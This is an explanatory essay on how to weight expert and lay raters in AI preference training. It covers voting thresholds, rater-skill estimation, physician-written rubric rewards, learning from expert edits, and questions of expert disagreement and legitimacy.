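Suppose a model can give an excellent answer or a merely good one. Experts prefer the excellent answer 95% of the time, and lay raters prefer it 30% of the time. If experts carry a share w of the total weight, the excellent answer's share of the vote is

0.95w + 0.30(1 − w)

This passes 50% when w is above 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. Experts can therefore have less than half the weight and still decide the outcome, because they favour their choice by a wider margin than lay raters favour theirs.

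If e and l are the shares of experts and lay raters who prefer the excellent answer, experts need more than (0.5 − l)/(e − l) of the total weight for that answer to win a majority. The table shows how this threshold rises as either share falls.

| Experts who prefer the excellent answer | Lay raters: 45% | Lay raters: 30% | Lay raters: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 75% | 17% | 44% | 62% |
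| 60% | 33% | 67% | 80% |

If most experts also prefer the merely good answer, no weighting helps.

In the reader studies, about 73% of trained readers' votes on quality favoured the human text over the prompted models' text, compared with 43% of general readers' votes. Trained readers would have needed about 23% of the total voting weight for the overall result to favour the human text. They made up only 5% of the participants, so each of their votes would have had to count between five and six times as much as a general reader's.

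Near the threshold, preference fine-tuning turns a small change in the experts' weight into a large change in the model's outputs. In the 95% and 30% example, suppose both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1. Increasing the experts' weight from 25% to 40% raises the excellent answer's share of outputs from 18% to 92%. An excellent answer that starts out rare needs more expert weight. If it starts at 1% and the good answer at 99%, experts need about 48% of the weight to make the two equally common.

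Giving experts more weight changes which answer scores highest, but the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and training still concentrates the model's outputs on the highest-scoring answers. Giving more weight to literary editors, for example, might therefore replace one uniform style with another.

### Estimating each rater's skill

Developers often don't know which raters are experts. A standard method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates skill from how raters' labels agree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to comparisons of answers, where the possible labels are "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". It works as follows:

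1. Guess the right label for each comparison, usually from the majority vote.
2. For each rater, calculate how often they give each label when the right one is A, B or a tie.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each label is right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step multiplies how common a label t is overall by the probability of each rater's vote if t is right:

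P(t is right) ∝ P(t) × P(first rater's vote | t) × P(second rater's vote | t) × …

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. A rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so A is probably better even though it lost the vote. Six of the weaker raters would have to choose B before it became more likely to be the better answer.

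Huang and colleagues used 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. They dropped the pairs their method classed as ties, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 was 46.6%, compared with 43.7% when every rater counted equally. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the win rate was slightly lower than with equal weighting, at 77.1% compared with 78.2%.

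Some of the Llama gain had little to do with recognising skill. Just discarding the comparisons that raters felt least sure about raised the win rate to 45.2%. The full method also classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12%, so it may have helped largely by removing disputed pairs.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate skill while training the model. Each rater has an expertise value s between 0 and 1. With K possible labels,

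P(rater gives a label) = s × P(model gives that label) + (1 − s)/K

A rater with s = 0 is guessing at random, and their labels have little effect on training. The method works even when each item has only one label, so that voting is impossible. On three sets of real crowd labels, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The alternatives included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. However, the researchers built each pool from the most and least accurate raters, which made differences in skill unusually easy to detect. The tasks, such as judging whether a comment was a personal attack, also had accepted answers.

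Skill estimates can go badly wrong when most raters share a misconception. Suppose one expert and four lay raters judge 100 comparisons. All five are right on 60, but on the other 40 the lay raters all make the same mistake and only the expert is right. If the first guesses come from the majority vote, the lay raters appear to be right every time and the expert only 60% of the time, so the method gives the expert less weight. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because the method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, four people would almost never make the same 40 mistakes, so the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right.

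Developers can reduce this risk by testing raters on questions with verified answers, or by trusting credentials at the start. Both methods require some knowledge of who is right before raters vote.

A specialist who judges only a few difficult cases may look unreliable because there is little data on them. Huang and colleagues found that most raters with extremely low scores had labelled very few comparisons. A rater's skill also varies by subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues' method can learn a separate value for each rater on each task, but it then has fewer labels for estimating each value.

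### Turning experts' criteria into rewards

Unlike a vote, a rubric records why an expert prefers an answer. HealthBench is a prominent source of rubric criteria. Its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries and collected 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table compares several ways of using the same prompts.

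| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge model's overall rating | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics clearly worked better than the judge's unaided rating, but a model with good reference answers wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. Experts may therefore contribute as much by supplying a good answer as by listing what makes it good. All of these scores depend on physicians' criteria, so the test favours models trained on similar criteria.

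*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' judgments on a larger scale. It used 7,034 medical questions from users, each with two answers and an existing preference label, usually from a layperson. Three physicians relabeled each pair. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to explain the physicians' majority choice, one physician suggested changes and another checked them. The work involved 111 physicians, took 632 hours and cost about $15,000.

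The researchers used the rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also condensed the criteria into 119 general principles that GPT-5.1 could use to write rubrics for new questions.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Separate test of medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
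| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics based on the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The physicians' revisions helped on HealthBench but not on the safety test. The drafts already reflected which answers physicians preferred, so expertise may have added more than this comparison shows. Measuring its value would require training another model on rubrics drafted from the original users' choices. The principles worked about as well as individually revised rubrics, which suggests that physicians needn't write criteria for every new question.

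Having physicians write the criteria doesn't remove the problems of rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis with HealthBench's criteria and found the same patterns in a weaker form.

### Learning from edits and from excellent work

An expert can also correct an answer directly. The original and the edited version then form a training pair, and because most of the text is the same, the differences show what the expert wanted to change. When a rater chooses between two independently written answers, the choice could reflect any of dozens of differences, and both answers might be poor.

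*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by professional writers to train reward models to prefer the edited version and to predict quality scores for both versions. On a benchmark that combines five sets of writing judgments, the best model agreed with the human choice 74% of the time on average, compared with 60.5% for a leading general reward model. On the one set with crowd ratings instead of expert ones, the best model scored 51%, about the same as guessing. A reward model that has learned experts' taste may therefore be poor at predicting what the public likes.

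Part of the 74% comes from one set in which the reward model nearly always scored human text above an AI imitation. An AI detector did equally well on that set. On pairs where people wrote both texts, the reward model was right 67% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the reward model could improve new writing. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit drafts, generated 20 edited versions of each draft and used the reward model to select one. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the selected edit, none of which was written by a human. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. Experts' judgments clearly led to writing that other experts preferred, although the researchers used the reward model only to select edits, not to train the models that wrote them.

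Editing can only improve a story so much, because an expert may polish the prose and leave a dull idea unchanged. The researchers suspected that their reward model couldn't properly reward the best human writing. Before comparing models with acclaimed authors, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning writers and 80 published paragraphs by writing students to the reward model's training data.

Fine-tuning on excellent work needs no raters, since publishers, critics and prize juries have already selected the examples. In the reader study, Chakrabarty and colleagues split each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained GPT-4o to write the excerpt from its description. This fine-tuning made trained readers prefer the AI text, and it cost a median of $81 per author. Fine-tuning on authors with more published text did not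 give noticeably better results.

The same approach worked poorly in medicine, where SFT on experts' answers scored lowest in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. Lyu and colleagues applied SFT to answers that GPT-5.1 had written using physicians' criteria and ideal answers. Scores rose on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones. One likely reason is that the right medical advice changes with the patient, unlike an author's style, which appears on every page.

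### What if the experts disagree or are wrong?

The three physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study were unanimous on 55% of pairs, so two of them agreed on about 70% on average. Each physician matched the original users' labels on 60 to 64%. Physicians and users chose the same answer more often than not, so giving physicians extra weight would matter only where the two groups disagreed. If all pairs were equally clear, 55% unanimity would mean that each physician chose the physicians' favourite about 82% of the time. If lay raters chose it 30% of the time, the threshold would be 39% instead of 31%.

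Finding better physicians may not reduce disagreement much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case.

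The 2.4% measures whether some physicians are consistently stricter than others. Physicians could still differ in skill, since one could be right more often without being stricter. The study did find one cause of disagreement that developers can address. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked relevant information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Writing clearer cases may therefore help more than reweighting the physicians who judge them.

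Experts can also agree on a mistake. Doctors commonly prescribed bed rest for back pain until clinical trials in the 1980s and 1990s showed that staying active was better. A reward model trained on physicians' votes before those trials would have taught a language model to recommend bed rest, which laypeople still expect. Weighting physicians by a skill estimate based on agreement with their peers would have made the problem worse, because the first to change their minds would have received less weight.

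As models improve, experts may end up where lay raters are now. If a model finds a better treatment that most physicians consider careless, e falls below 50% and giving physicians more weight makes the answer worse. Expert labels may not reveal when this happens. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 already agrees with physicians on HealthBench about as well as physicians agree with each other. A model that disagrees with physicians more often could be either worse or better than they are.

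In some fields, experts who find that they prefer AI output may change their standard of quality. After the trained writers learned that they had preferred AI text, many told Chakrabarty and Dhillon in interviews that they now placed the value of writing in the author's process and intention, which a reader can't judge from an unlabelled excerpt.

### Who is an expert on questions of value?

A physician can estimate how long a treatment would extend a patient's life and what side effects it would have. But medical training gives the physician no special right to decide for the patient whether three more months of life are worth those side effects.

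In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers need to decide what raters are for before choosing whom to ask. Raters can extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something the developers don't know, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. The table adapts Coyne's examples.

| Question | Raters' role | Whom to choose |
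|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority to decide | A random and representative group |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the developers' judgment | People who can predict what the developers want |

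Giving experts more weight makes sense for the medication dose. For the election question, it would undermine the reason for asking the public, since the group's authority comes from being representative. The election question also has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that the decision whether to state it needs public legitimacy.

Skill estimates can treat a difference in values as a lack of skill. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, which they treat as a statistical summary, not as an objectively correct answer. This assumption is reasonable if raters disagree because some of them misread a dosage. If they disagree because they belong to different religions, the method will score members of the minority as less reliable and reduce their influence, even though a representative vote should count them equally.

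Moral philosophers could be considered experts on values because they have practice in finding contradictions and foreseeing what a principle implies. If moral questions have correct answers, philosophers' judgments may be evidence about them. But philosophers disagree about many of these questions, and developers have no answer key for identifying the best philosophers. People who live with the consequences of a decision can also know things that philosophers don't. For example, a wheelchair user may recognise that travel advice that seems helpful is useless. Coyne notes that finding such harms requires a wide range of raters, which may mean including more people from small groups than a proportional sample would.

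Coyne argues that developers have a legitimate say over matters such as style, and that leaving decisions to them makes it clear who is responsible for harm. He warns against presenting raters as independent while removing those who disagree with the developers, because this makes the raters appear responsible when they never had real control.

Coyne recommends rating each quality of an answer separately, with different raters for each. Physicians could judge whether medical advice is accurate, patients whether they can understand it, and a representative group whether the model should give it at all. Someone must still decide how much each judgment counts when they conflict. Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, calls for the developers' judgment, evidence or public authority. Physicians can't work out from their knowledge of dosages how much precision to give up for an answer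 that more patients will understand.
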